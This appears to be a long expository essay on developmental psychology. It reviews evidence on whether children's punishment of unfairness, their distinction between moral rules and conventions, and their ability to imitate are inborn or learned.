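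McAuliffe and colleagues tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in six countries without telling them whom to punish. The children learned that an absent child had either split six candies equally or kept them all. They could accept the division or cancel it, so that nobody got anything. Some children had to give up one of their own candies each time they cancelled, while others gave up nothing.

The table compares the odds of children cancelling a selfish division with the odds of them cancelling an equal one. Children in every country punished selfishness more, but the size of the difference varied greatly.

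| Country | Children | Odds of punishing selfish rather than equal division | Older children distinguished the two | When punishing was costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 106 | 50 times higher | More | Punished less |
| United States | 62 | 8 times higher | More | Punished less |
| Vanuatu | 130 | 6 times higher | Less | No clear effect |
| Peru | 93 | 4 times higher | More | No clear effect |
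| India | 49 | 4 times higher | More | No clear effect |
| Uganda | 95 | 2 times higher | Perhaps slightly more | Punished selfishness more |

Differences within a country can be nearly as large as differences between countries. When the researchers separated the urban and rural sites they had combined in Vanuatu, the odds ratio was about 25 times higher in one than in the other, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Canada and Uganda.

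McAuliffe's team argue in *Children across societies punish unfairness* that a behaviour that appears fairly early in diverse cultures is probably a core part of being human. It is impressive that the results point in the same direction across societies, but all the sites had formal schooling, and teachers in many countries tell children to share equally. The youngest children had also had five years to learn from their families.

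### Whether children punish for the sake of justice

Researchers distinguish two main motives for punishing. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* describes retribution as punishing an offender in return for a past wrong, and contrasts it with punishing to prevent future ones. Adults in laboratory games will pay to punish even when they think the offender will never find out and so can't learn from it. Heyes accepts this as evidence that retribution alone can motivate punishment.

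*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues that children first punish because they want equality, retribution and relief for the victim, and add strategic concerns about their reputation or their own protection only when they are older. Young children punish selectively, give up rewards to do it and often have nothing to gain.

Several experiments fit this argument. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Restorative Justice in Children*, found that three-year-olds intervened for victims as much as for themselves. In *Costly third-party punishment in young children*, six-year-olds punished unfair proposals more than fair ones but five-year-olds did not, and the children punished less when they had to give something up to do it. Infants may show a forerunner of this behavior. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party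 punishment by preverbal infants*, showed eight-month-olds a screen on which looking at a character made a stone crush it. They concluded from five experiments with 120 babies that the babies punished antisocial characters. But babies look at things for many reasons, and since the hill experiment did not replicate in a much larger sample, this finding needs a large replication too.

An adult was usually present, which weakens the case against strategic motives. In House's experiment, children punished by handing a token to the experimenter. A five-year-old may want the experimenter to think she is good, even if she does not think about her reputation in the abstract.

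The punishment games also leave it unclear what children object to. When children cancelled an equal division in McAuliffe's experiment, they took three candies from a recipient who had done nothing wrong. When they cancelled a selfish division, the recipient had no candies to lose. Children who only wanted to avoid hurting the innocent would therefore seem to be punishing selfishness. Children who wanted everyone to have the same amount would also cancel the selfish division, even if they didn't want retribution. Experimenters could separate these motives by having a machine make the unequal division. Children who wanted retribution should then accept it, while those who wanted equality should still cancel it.

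Heyes connects the human desire to punish with aggression in other animals, which may enjoy it. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight and come to prefer places where they have fought. But in *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Children's Third-Party Punishment*, children neither enjoyed punishing much nor expected to. If that finding is right, their motive is more like a sense of duty than a desire for pleasure, and the comparison with rodents explains less than Heyes hopes.

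Even a sincere wish for justice could be learned, since a child who had learned to value fairness for its own sake would behave just as the 2026 article describes.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

Heyes cites field experiments in Western countries in which people seldom paid to punish on behalf of others when they thought nobody was watching. She also cites ethnographic evidence that people in small-scale societies rarely punish offenders who have not seriously harmed them or their relatives. She concludes that laboratory games exaggerate the desire to punish, because the experimenter is always watching and players want to make a good impression.

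*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes two field studies with mixed findings on third-party involvement. Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield examined 444 offences among the Mentawai of Indonesia and found no evidence that third parties punished anyone. The victims demanded payment or other penalties themselves, and third parties often mediated. Polly Wiessner, however, found that in 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties often played important roles, mainly to repair relationships.

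A larger survey seems to contradict Heyes. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues analysed 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They found third-party punishment in about 94 percent of the societies and punishment by victims in about 67 percent. Some of this punishment took place without courts or police. Among the Mbuti, for instance, a whole camp might ridicule or shun an offender.

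The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they measure different things. Garfield and colleagues counted a type of punishment as present in a society if at least two passages clearly described it, while Singh and Garfield counted how often it followed an offence. If third parties punished one offence in 500, ethnographers who wrote about a society for decades could easily mention two cases, but a researcher who checked 444 offences would have a 41 percent chance of finding none. Garfield and colleagues also used only passages that a database had filed under subjects such as sanctions and the execution of justice, so their survey can't show how often ordinary offences lead to punishment.

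The survey raises a different problem for the evolved-system view. Garfield and colleagues found that most punishment on behalf of the wider community was collective and had the community's approval. When a camp laughs at a thief together, its members share the risk, and each may sacrifice almost nothing. This looks very different from a public goods game, in which a lone player secretly pays to punish a stranger. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from ethnographies what people gave up to punish others or why they did it.

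Rare punishment doesn't prove that people lack the desire to punish. In a laboratory game, punishers pay a small, fixed price and the target usually can't retaliate, whereas someone who punishes a thief in a village may face revenge from the thief's relatives. Sripada and Stich allow for stronger motives to override the desire to punish, and fear is an obvious example. To test whether fear suppresses punishment in daily life or a wish to impress the experimenter inflates it in the laboratory, researchers could keep the small price and the protection from revenge but make each player's choices untraceable, even by the experimenters. If players then punished much less, the original laboratory results would mostly reflect a desire to look good. If they punished as much as before, fear would be the better explanation for why people rarely punish in daily life.

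## Whether children separate moral rules from conventions by nature

A man who steals from the collection plate at a funeral and a man who turns up in swimming trunks both break norms, and the other mourners will object to both. But many people would say the theft is wrong in a different way. The family could make swimwear acceptable by asking everyone to wear it, but it couldn't make stealing acceptable by announcing it. Psychologists call this the moral–conventional distinction. If young children everywhere draw it, they may have inherited a separate way of thinking about morality, in addition to the norm system that Sripada and Stich propose, which treats all norms alike.

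### Turiel's questions

The psychologist Elliot Turiel began to study the distinction in the 1970s. His predecessors Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that young children see every rule as something adults impose and enforce. Turiel doubted this and devised a task to test it. A researcher tells a child about someone who pushes another child off a swing, and about someone who wears pyjamas to school. After each story, the researcher asks questions like these:

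- Is it OK to do that, and if not, how bad is it?
- What if the teacher said there was no rule against it? Would it be OK then?
- Would it be OK at another school, or in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

Children usually say that pushing someone is seriously wrong because it hurts them, and that it would still be wrong at another school or if the teacher allowed it. They think wearing pyjamas to school is less serious and would be fine if the teacher allowed it, and they explain the rule by what people expect or what the teacher wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children respond differently to the two kinds of offence by their fourth birthday. This was strong evidence against Piaget's and Kohlberg's accounts of moral development.

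Turiel's collaborator Judith Smetana found the pattern in preschoolers in 1981. For *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments* (2012), Smetana, Rote and colleagues followed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, for a year. At the first session, the children as a group distinguished moral from conventional offences on every question. This doesn't show that the youngest children made the distinction, which Smetana (2012) describes elsewhere as present at three and more reliable by four.

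Turiel's followers claim that children's answers about a rule are linked. A child who thinks a rule holds whatever the teacher says, they argue, will also think it holds in other countries and will justify it by harm, rights or justice. This is a stronger claim than that children think hitting is worse than wearing pyjamas. If the linked answers often don't occur together, the task may not have revealed two natural kinds of rule.

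Turiel does not think the distinction between moral rules and conventions is innate. On his account, a child who sees someone pushed off a swing and crying remembers what pain is like, imagines the same scene without the push, and concludes, without being taught, that people shouldn't push. But "it would be better if she weren't hurt" does not imply "people ought not to hurt her", and Turiel doesn't explain how a three-year-old gets from one to the other. The philosopher Susan Dwyer fills this gap with an inherited moral grammar. She argues that such a grammar best explains why the distinction is universal and appears so early, but her argument depends on the distinction really being universal.

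### Offences that hurt nobody

Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indians also condemned a widow who ate fish several times a week, and an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The Indians' answers to further questions suggested that they saw these as moral offences, and they treated hardly any rule as a mere convention.

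Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from reaching salvation, and that fish would arouse the widow and might lead her to offend her husband's spirit. Anyone who believed this would think the meals did harm.

In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias addressed this reply by asking people directly whether anyone was hurt by offences such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poor Brazilian city, were more likely to treat these as moral offences than people in Philadelphia, and people in Porto Alegre, a richer Brazilian city, fell in between. Social class mattered more than city, and in all three cities poorer people were more likely to see the offences as moral ones.

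However, Haidt and his colleagues asked whether someone should stop or punish the offender, not whether an authority could make the act acceptable. Their question doesn't separate the two kinds of rule, because people punish breaches of convention too. Edward Royzman and his colleagues also suspect that the hypothetical questions are hard. They found that Americans who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They suggested that this could explain the class differences, but they did not compare richer and poorer people to test the idea.

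Later work avoids some of these problems. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues asked people in Mongolia and China questions close to Turiel's, and also asked about harm. Many participants said that acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed nobody but were wrong whatever the authorities said. In 1991, Turiel's own group had similarly found that many American students thought incest was wrong everywhere, whatever the law, but justified this by biology, religion or custom and not by harm. Turiel and his colleagues decided not to call these judgments moral. That makes the link between morality and harm true by definition, and so much less interesting as a discovery.

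Children, too, sometimes give a "moral" answer to one question about a rule and a "conventional" answer to another. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that no authority could change certain religious rules, but they did not apply the rules to everyone. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, children gave mostly "moral" answers about mixed bathing and about calling a teacher by his first name.

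### Disgust

Shaun Nichols suggests that some harmless offences seem moral because of the emotions they arouse. He thinks people learn rules from others, but that a rule seems independent of authority if breaking it arouses a strong emotion, such as distress at harm or disgust at other things. In a 2002 experiment, he told people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. Participants tended to think this would be wrong even if the hosts had said it was fine, and those who were more easily disgusted were more likely to think so. But here too the answers were mixed, because the college students among them did not extend the rule to other countries.

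Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's behaviour affected anyone negatively. 71 percent of participants said it did, mostly thinking of the other guests. When the researchers measured sensitivity to disgust two weeks before telling the story, it no longer predicted people's answers. Royzman (2011) notes that perceived harm also predicted judgements about incest between siblings better than emotion did. This is a good reply to Nichols, but it stretches the idea of harm. If upsetting the other guests counts as harm, then breaking a convention can be harmful too, for example by wearing swimming trunks to a funeral.

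### Harm that an authority allows

Most studies of the moral/conventional task had used harms that children commit on a playground, even in studies of murderers. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harms. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. The table shows the percentage who said it was OK.

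| Act | OK if allowed, or in a distant society | OK if forbidden, or in a more recent one |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in training elite soldiers | 58% if allowed | 9% if forbidden |
| Hitting | 52% if allowed | 14% if forbidden |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% if allowed | 5% if forbidden |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% if allowed | 6% if forbidden |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% if allowed | 1% if forbidden |
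| Pulling hair | 14% if allowed | 4% if forbidden |
| Whipping a drunken sailor | About 50%, 300 years ago | About 10%, in 2004 |
| Slavery | 11%, Greece and Rome | 7%, American South |

These results refute the claim that people regard every harmful offence as wrong whatever the authorities say. But in four of the six stories about permission, most people still condemned the act when it was allowed, so the results don't show that people treat rules against harm as conventions, like rules about wearing pyjamas. Permission may also change what kind of act it is. A soldier who joins a course that everyone knows includes rough interrogation has arguably agreed to it, unlike a soldier whose sergeant ignores an order against abuse.

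In their reply, Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza proposed that people see a harmful act as wrong everywhere, and beyond any authority's power to permit, if they object to it as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. They also repeated part of the experiment. In the original study, 41 percent of participants condemned whipping done in 2004 but accepted whipping done 300 years ago, compared with 16 percent in the repetition. The results for abuse in military training were the same in both studies.

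Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009) reply in *On the Morality of Harm* that some rights are local. A fifteen-year-old could get a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and the New Zealand parliament could have changed that. So the proposal can only be about rights that people consider universal and inalienable. But anyone who thinks a right is inalienable already thinks that no authority can remove it, so the proposal amounts to little more than the claim that people are consistent. This objection seems right. Neither side's data explain why people come to think that any rights are universal, which is the more interesting question.

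### Distance in seven societies

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies*, tested adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. They reasoned that people benefit from condemning an offence mainly when it happens nearby, where others can see whose side they take. If moral judgment evolved for this purpose, people should care less about offences that are distant, long past or accepted by local authorities. The results broadly fitted this prediction, which the researchers call moral parochialism.

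Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, objected that the pattern does not hold when people see an injustice. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had tested whether distance and authority make any difference to judgments of harm, rights and justice, other things being equal. Both sides can be partly right. Suppose someone rates the badness of a beating as 9 out of 10 if it happened here last week and 7 if it happened abroad a century ago. The lower rating would be evidence that distance affects moral judgment, but the person still thinks both beatings were wrong, which counts against the view that people treat harm as local custom.

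*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports similar levels of parochialism in Seoul and Los Angeles and presents this as further support for an evolved mechanism. But general learning could produce the same pattern, since children everywhere hear more about offences close to home and get more approval for condemning them. The prediction of parochialism also shows that an evolved moral psychology need not include rules people apply everywhere. Fessler and Dwyer both appeal to human nature but expect nearly opposite answers to Turiel's questions.

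### Which conventions researchers ask about

Most of these challenges are based on studies of adults, but Yazdi (2022), in *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, tested 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and Korea with standard stories. On a six-point scale, Canadian children rated breaches of convention as 0.50 points more acceptable than moral offences. The difference was 0.34 in Korea, 0.28 in India and 0.09 in Iran, and only the Canadian figure was statistically significant.

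One story can greatly affect the results when a study has only three or four of each kind. Korean children rated calling a teacher by her first name as far worse than the other breaches of convention, probably because respect for elders matters so much in Korea. In Iran, wearing a bathing suit to school could break the law as well as a dress code. Yazdi therefore gave 63 Iranian children aged 5 to 14 extra stories about local customs that had no legal or religious force, such as not wearing house slippers to a party. The children rated breaches of these customs as 0.44 points more acceptable than moral offences, but rated the standard breaches of convention as about as bad as moral offences.

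The ratings alone don't prove much. Yazdi chose the new customs partly because breaking them has no serious consequences, so a child who ranked offences only by how much trouble they cause would give the same ratings. The children's other answers are more informative. They thought telling a joke during prayer was about as bad as a moral offence, but would be more acceptable in a faraway country. They most often explained moral offences by injury, breaches of custom by disrespect or disorder, and religious offences by religion. So they recognised at least three kinds of rule, and Turiel's two categories may be too few. Yazdi and her colleagues published a version of this research in 2026. Dahl and Srinivasan cite it as evidence that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, which is a more modest claim than that children everywhere separate morality from convention.

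Seriousness may explain some of the earlier results as well. At a conference in 2002, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children no longer distinguished moral from conventional offences when the offences were equally serious. The children also gave similar answers for both kinds about whether the rule could change, and similar reasons. If larger studies confirmed this, the "package" would look more like a by-product of how bad children think an offence is.

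### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy usually reason normally and know what society forbids, but they feel little guilt or remorse. If they could not tell moral rules from conventions, the ability to do so would seem to depend on something other than general intelligence. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's task to ten psychopaths and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated moral and conventional offences alike.

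Researchers interpret this differently. It might mean that psychopaths lack an inherited moral mechanism. In *Is morality innate*, the philosopher Prinz (2007), who rejects moral nativism, takes it as evidence that moral understanding depends on emotion. A child who didn't mind other people's distress would have trouble learning why hitting differs from wearing pyjamas, even if nobody inherits any moral rules.

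The finding that psychopaths struggle to tell moral offences from conventional ones may be wrong. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice format that made it harder to give answers just to look good. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders distinguished the two kinds of offence. A sample of that size would detect a moderate correlation of 0.3 nearly nine times out of ten, so a large deficit is unlikely. In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies using this and other tasks and concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment seem subtle. The psychopathy evidence is now too weak to support a separate moral mechanism.

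### Three explanations

By about four, children in many societies think hurting someone for no reason is wrong even if no rule forbids it, but they don't think this way about at least some matters of dress and manners. This finding has survived the criticism and has three main explanations.

Children may inherit some of the distinction. Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron suggest that humans have a built-in prohibition on harming people, which gives special force to any rule they learn that prevents harm. This proposal requires much less to be innate than a whole moral grammar does. Haidt's moral foundations theory attributes more to natural selection. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) explains that the theory proposes evolved concerns with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which different cultures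 emphasise to different degrees. The theory can accommodate moral objections to a widow eating fish or to misuse of the national flag, but it abandons the simple division between harm and convention that made Turiel's results look like evidence for an innate moral domain.

The second explanation is that children learn the distinction from harm and from how adults respond to it. A child who encounters one push or slap a day between her first and fourth birthdays has about 1,100 chances to learn. The victim cries both at home and at nursery, whether or not a teacher has mentioned a rule. Wearing pyjamas causes trouble at school but not at bedtime, which is direct evidence that the rule depends on the setting. Caregivers can add to the lesson by responding to hitting with a command, with anger or by explaining that it hurts, as Essler and Paulus describe. Children whose parents have abused or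 neglected them also pass Turiel's task, which suggests that children don't need careful moral teaching at home, although these children have had ample experience of harm to learn from.

*The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed children from the age of two and a half to three and a half. Individual children's levels of protest at moral offences were stable over the year, but their levels of protest at breaches of convention were not. This fits the learning account, because harm looks much the same everywhere and conventions don't, but an inherited aversion to harm would also make moral protest stable. Even on the learning account, children must inherit something, since a child who didn't care about crying would learn little from it. Dahl and Srinivasan point out that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry. A general sensitivity to distress, with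 no moral rule in it, may be enough, and it would be one of Heyes's "Small Ordinary" changes.

The third explanation comes from the philosopher Edouard Machery, who argues that norms are universal but morality is a historical invention. On his view, people everywhere think about what others must and must not do, but only some cultures came to treat certain norms as a special class called "moral". He points out that words for "good" and "bad" are much more widespread than words that mean "moral". Stich has also questioned whether the answers to Turiel's questions identify a natural category. His doubt is compatible with the norm system he proposed with Sripada, which never required a separate component for morality.

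Machery's thesis fits the differing answers from Orthodox Jewish children, American students and people in Mongolia and China. It explains less well why such young children treat hitting as special. But it doesn't really need to, because a child can understand that hitting hurts without putting hitting, broken promises and unfair shares into one category. The category would be the invention, and children would learn it from the adults who use it, much as Heyes thinks they learn to think explicitly about norms in general. Researchers could test this by asking children in several societies to sort many kinds of offence into groups of their own choosing, and seeing whether anything like "moral" emerges where adults have no word for it.

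An experiment with invented rules could help separate the other two explanations. Researchers could tell four-year-olds about an imaginary animal that feels pain whenever someone stacks blue blocks, and another that doesn't. For each animal, some children would hear an adult say "we don't stack blue blocks here", and others would hear the adult talk about feelings. If adults' responses create the distinction, the wording should strongly affect children's judgments, even about the animal that feels no pain. If the children attended only to the pain, they might have inherited a prohibition on harm or learned one from their own bumps and quarrels. To tell which, researchers would have to compare children of the same age who had seen very different numbers of quarrels.

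## Whether imitation is inborn or learned

A child who gets hit by a swing can work out from the pain alone that hitting people is bad. She can't work out in the same way how people in her village greet an elder, or how low to bow, so she has to watch others and copy their movements. According to Stanford, Robert Boyd thinks many practices spread because people copy them without understanding what they are good for.

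Imitation is also the part of Heyes's theory that researchers have tested most thoroughly. Many who study cultural evolution have assumed that humans are born able to imitate, because culture seems to need imitation to get started. If children learn to imitate, an ability that looked like an instinct is a cognitive gadget, and it is more plausible that thinking about norms is one too. That would not prove that thinking about norms is learned, since people could learn to imitate and still inherit a norm system.

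### The correspondence problem

Most researchers now use "imitation" in a narrow sense, to mean copying the form of a body movement. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a father who picks up a block with his whole hand while his daughter watches. If she then picks one up with her fingertips, she has not imitated him, even if the block ends up in the same place. To check whether a child who uses her whole hand is copying, researchers show her each grip on different occasions and see whether her own grip changes to match.

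Grips are fairly easy to copy because the girl can look at her own hand and adjust it. Raising her eyebrows is harder. She can see her father's eyebrows but can only feel her own, so it is unclear how she could know which of her movements would look like his. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. It is worst for facial expressions and whole-body movements such as bowing, which matter a great deal in manners and ritual. Technology may depend less on imitation. In one experiment, people tried to build tall towers of raw spaghetti, and successive groups improved as much by seeing only the previous group's finished towers as by watching the builders.

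### An inborn match

Piaget thought babies could not copy facial gestures until they were about 8 to 12 months old. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies could do so at two or three weeks. In their first experiment, an adult showed six babies four gestures, such as sticking out the tongue and opening the mouth. Students watched videos of the babies and judged which gestures they were copying, without knowing which one each baby had just seen. For each gesture, the students were most likely to think a baby was copying it when the baby had just seen it.

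The second experiment, with twelve babies, prevented the adult from adjusting his performance to the baby's responses. Each baby sucked a pacifier while the adult made a gesture. The adult then went back to a blank expression and took the pacifier out. The babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing the adult stick out his tongue than after seeing him open his mouth, and opened their mouths more after seeing him open his.

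Meltzoff and Moore proposed that babies translate what they see and feel into a common "supramodal" code, which belongs to no single sense, and then compare the two. They suggested that this ability is innate, partly because they had seen a baby imitate an hour after birth. OECS objects that Meltzoff and Moore described the code only as neither visual nor bodily, without explaining how it works. This is a good objection to their explanation, but newborns could have the ability even if nobody can explain it.

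### Links built by experience

Heyes and Elizabeth Ray proposed a different solution in 2000, called associative sequence learning. When a baby watches her own hand close, she sees and feels the movement at the same time. After many repetitions, the sight and the movement become linked, so seeing someone else's hand close prompts her to close hers. She needs only the kind of learning that led Pavlov's dogs to connect a sound with food, and she doesn't have to recognise that the two movements are alike.

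Links form when seeing and doing go together more often than chance. Psychologists often measure this as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(she sees the action when she does it) − P(she sees it when she doesn't)

Suppose a father opens his mouth on 60 percent of the occasions when his baby opens hers, and on 10 percent of comparable occasions when she doesn't. The contingency is the difference, 0.5, so she can learn the link between opening her mouth and seeing him open his. If he opened his mouth equally often whatever she did, the contingency would be 0, and she wouldn't learn the link however often she saw him do it.

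Babies can watch their own hands, but they need a mirror or other people to learn what their facial expressions look like. In a mirror, what a baby sees matches what she does almost exactly, but mirrors can't be essential, because people grew up without them for most of history. Adults also copy babies' expressions, which lets a baby see a smile while she feels herself smiling. Later, dances, clapping games and rituals let children see others make a movement while they make it themselves. A child who has linked the sight and feel of bending her knees, and of lowering her head, can combine those links to copy a curtsy she has never made before. According to Nichols and colleagues, Heyes accepts that a few links, such as those for smiling and frowning, might be innate.

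On this account, other animals should be able to imitate if they grow up with enough of the right experience. The evidence broadly fits. Chimpanzees raised by humans copied actions on objects as well as children aged 18 to 30 months did, and better than chimpanzees raised by their own mothers. Most of the dogs and parrots reported to imitate also lived closely with people.

### Whether newborns imitate

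If babies have to learn the link between seeing a facial gesture and making it, they should not be able to copy faces in their first days. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks. At each age, an experimenter showed them eleven things, including facial expressions, hand movements, sounds, and a spoon poking out of a tube. The researchers counted a gesture as imitated only if babies made it more often after seeing it than after seeing any of the other ten. No gesture met this standard at any age. Babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing someone do the same than after seeing the spoon, but not reliably more than after seeing an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

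The study also shows how earlier researchers could have found imitation. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared the tongue only with the open mouth, as many had done, they got a significant result at one week and at nine weeks. The result disappeared when they compared the tongue with the happy face instead.

Thirteen researchers, several of whom had themselves reported imitation in newborns, replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues, 2017). They listed eleven flaws in the design, including that newborns can't make some of the sounds, that the babies saw each gesture for 30 seconds at most, and that some babies were drowsy. They also reanalysed the data and found that, at all four ages, babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing someone do the same than they did on average after the other ten displays.

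They are right that beating all ten is a very strict test. If a real effect had an 80 percent chance of showing up in each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would show up in all ten only 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). The true figure would be higher because the comparisons share the same babies, but a real effect could still easily fail. However, an average that includes spoons and boxes is too lenient, because babies may just be more active when they see a face. Meltzoff (2018) addressed this by comparing the tongue only with the open mouth, the happy face and the sad face. The difference was still significant when all ages were combined.

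Something about a protruding tongue probably makes young babies stick out their own. Meltzoff argues that excitement alone can't explain this, because the other faces the babies saw were moving too. But a tongue might excite babies more than a smile does. An inborn code for matching other people's movements should also work for more than one gesture.

*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, pooled 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies made a gesture more often after seeing it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect. But the results varied greatly, and none of 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had thought important explained the variation. Results did differ by research group, and only six of the 16 groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as one would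 expect if researchers had left small studies that found little or no imitation unpublished.

Davis and colleagues suggest that either the successful laboratories do something important that nobody has identified, or newborns don't imitate and the positive results come from flexible methods and researchers' expectations. All seven members of Davis's team had worked on the Oostenbroek study, so they had expectations of their own. Still, the second explanation seems more likely. In Susan Jones's *Imitation in Infancy* (2007), parents tried to get 162 babies aged 6 to 20 months to copy eight simple behaviours. The six-month-olds copied none of them, and the ability appeared at different ages for different behaviours. It would be odd for babies to imitate at two weeks, stop by six months, and then start again one action at a time.

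In *Imitation*, Heyes (2016) concluded from the Oostenbroek study that humans learn to imitate. The study doesn't establish this, because unlearned abilities can also appear late. She still needs evidence that experience builds the links between seeing an action and performing it.

### Reversing a link

Some of this evidence comes from adults. When people watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger become slightly more active. In 2007, Caroline Catmur and her colleagues trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated their little-finger muscles more than their index-finger muscles.

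Associative sequence learning predicts this result, because it holds that the links depend only on which sights and movements have occurred together. Meltzoff and Moore's theory gives no reason to expect it, since there is no obvious reason for a system that matches movements to start mismatching them. However, training can also change inborn responses, so the experiment can't show that learning built the original link. It also doesn't test the harder cases, where people can't see their own movements, because people can see their own fingers.

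Mirror neurons are brain cells, first found in monkeys, that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform a similar one. Either inheritance or learning could make a cell respond to the matching action rather than a different one, so the existence of these cells doesn't settle whether imitation is inborn or learned, though many neuroscientists thought it would.

### Babies whose mothers copy them

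The most direct evidence from infancy comes from *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated* (2023), for which Essler, Becher and colleagues watched mothers play with their babies in a Munich laboratory. The Sector's *New study shows that imitation is a core aspect of infant skill* reports that babies whose mothers copied them more often at six months, and responded to them more sensitively, were better at imitating others at 18 months. In *Origin of cultural learning*, a statement from the researchers' university, LMU, Markus Paulus concludes that the ability to imitate is itself a product of cultural learning.

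The finding is what Heyes would predict, but Paulus's conclusion is too strong for a correlation. Mothers who copy their babies a lot may pass on genes that make their children attentive to other people. Lively babies may also give their mothers more to copy. The same problem arises in *Does mothers’ postnatal depression influence the development of imitation?* (2015), in which Perra, Phillips and colleagues tested 253 British babies at about 13 months. Those whose mothers had had postnatal depression were 72 percent less likely to imitate. Depressed mothers may copy their babies less, but depression also affects much else in a baby's life and is partly heritable.

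Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing which babies an adult copies. Somogyi and Esseily (2014), in *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants*, had an adult copy some babies' play and play with others without copying them. The babies then watched someone use a rake to reach a toy, and those the adult had copied learned best from the demonstration. But a few minutes of play are unlikely to have built new links for using a rake. The copying probably made the babies more interested in the adult, or more willing to learn from her. To test Heyes's theory, researchers could ask randomly chosen parents to copy one of their baby's expressions for several months, then see whether the babies became better at imitating that expression than others.

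Twins offer another way to separate genes from family life. In 2007, Fiona McEwen and her colleagues reported a study of 5,206 pairs of two-year-old twins in the United Kingdom. Genetic differences accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how well the children imitated, surroundings that twins shared for 42 percent, and everything else, including errors of measurement, for 28 percent. The calculation relies on identical twins sharing all their genes and non-identical twins sharing about half of the genes that vary:

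heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between non-identical twins)

shared surroundings = correlation between identical twins − heritability

Correlations of 0.72 for identical twins and 0.57 for fraternal twins, for example, would imply that genes account for 30 percent of the variation in imitation and shared surroundings for 42 percent. If parents helped to build the ability, we would expect shared surroundings to have a large effect. But like other heritability estimates, these figures account only for differences between children, not for how children become able to imitate.

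Overall, the evidence favours Heyes. Newborns probably don't have a general ability to imitate, training can change the links between seeing and performing an action in adults, and family environment affects imitation. No single study shows that learning solves the correspondence problem for faces, but engineers have trained robots to imitate using the same kind of associative learning, so such learning can at least produce imitation.

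### Copying useless steps

The ability to imitate does not explain why children want to. After watching an adult wave a stick over a box and then open it, children often wave the stick too, even when it plainly does nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation, and other apes do it much less. OECS leaves open whether children inherit a drive to copy or learn that copying brings approval.

If the drive is inherited, children everywhere should overimitate. In 2010, Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported that Bushman children in southern Africa overimitated about as much as children in Brisbane, Australia. But in 2015, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett tested the Aka, who forage in the forests of the Central African Republic, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. Among those who got the reward out, 60 percent of Aka children did so in their own way without imitating, compared with 15 percent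 of Ngandu children and 11 percent of Aka adults. Roman Stengelin and his colleagues compared further societies and gave their conclusion in the title of their 2020 article, *Cross-cultural variation in how much, but not whether, children overimitate*. These results would fit an inherited tendency that upbringing strengthens or weakens, but they would also fit a learned one if adults everywhere reward some copying.

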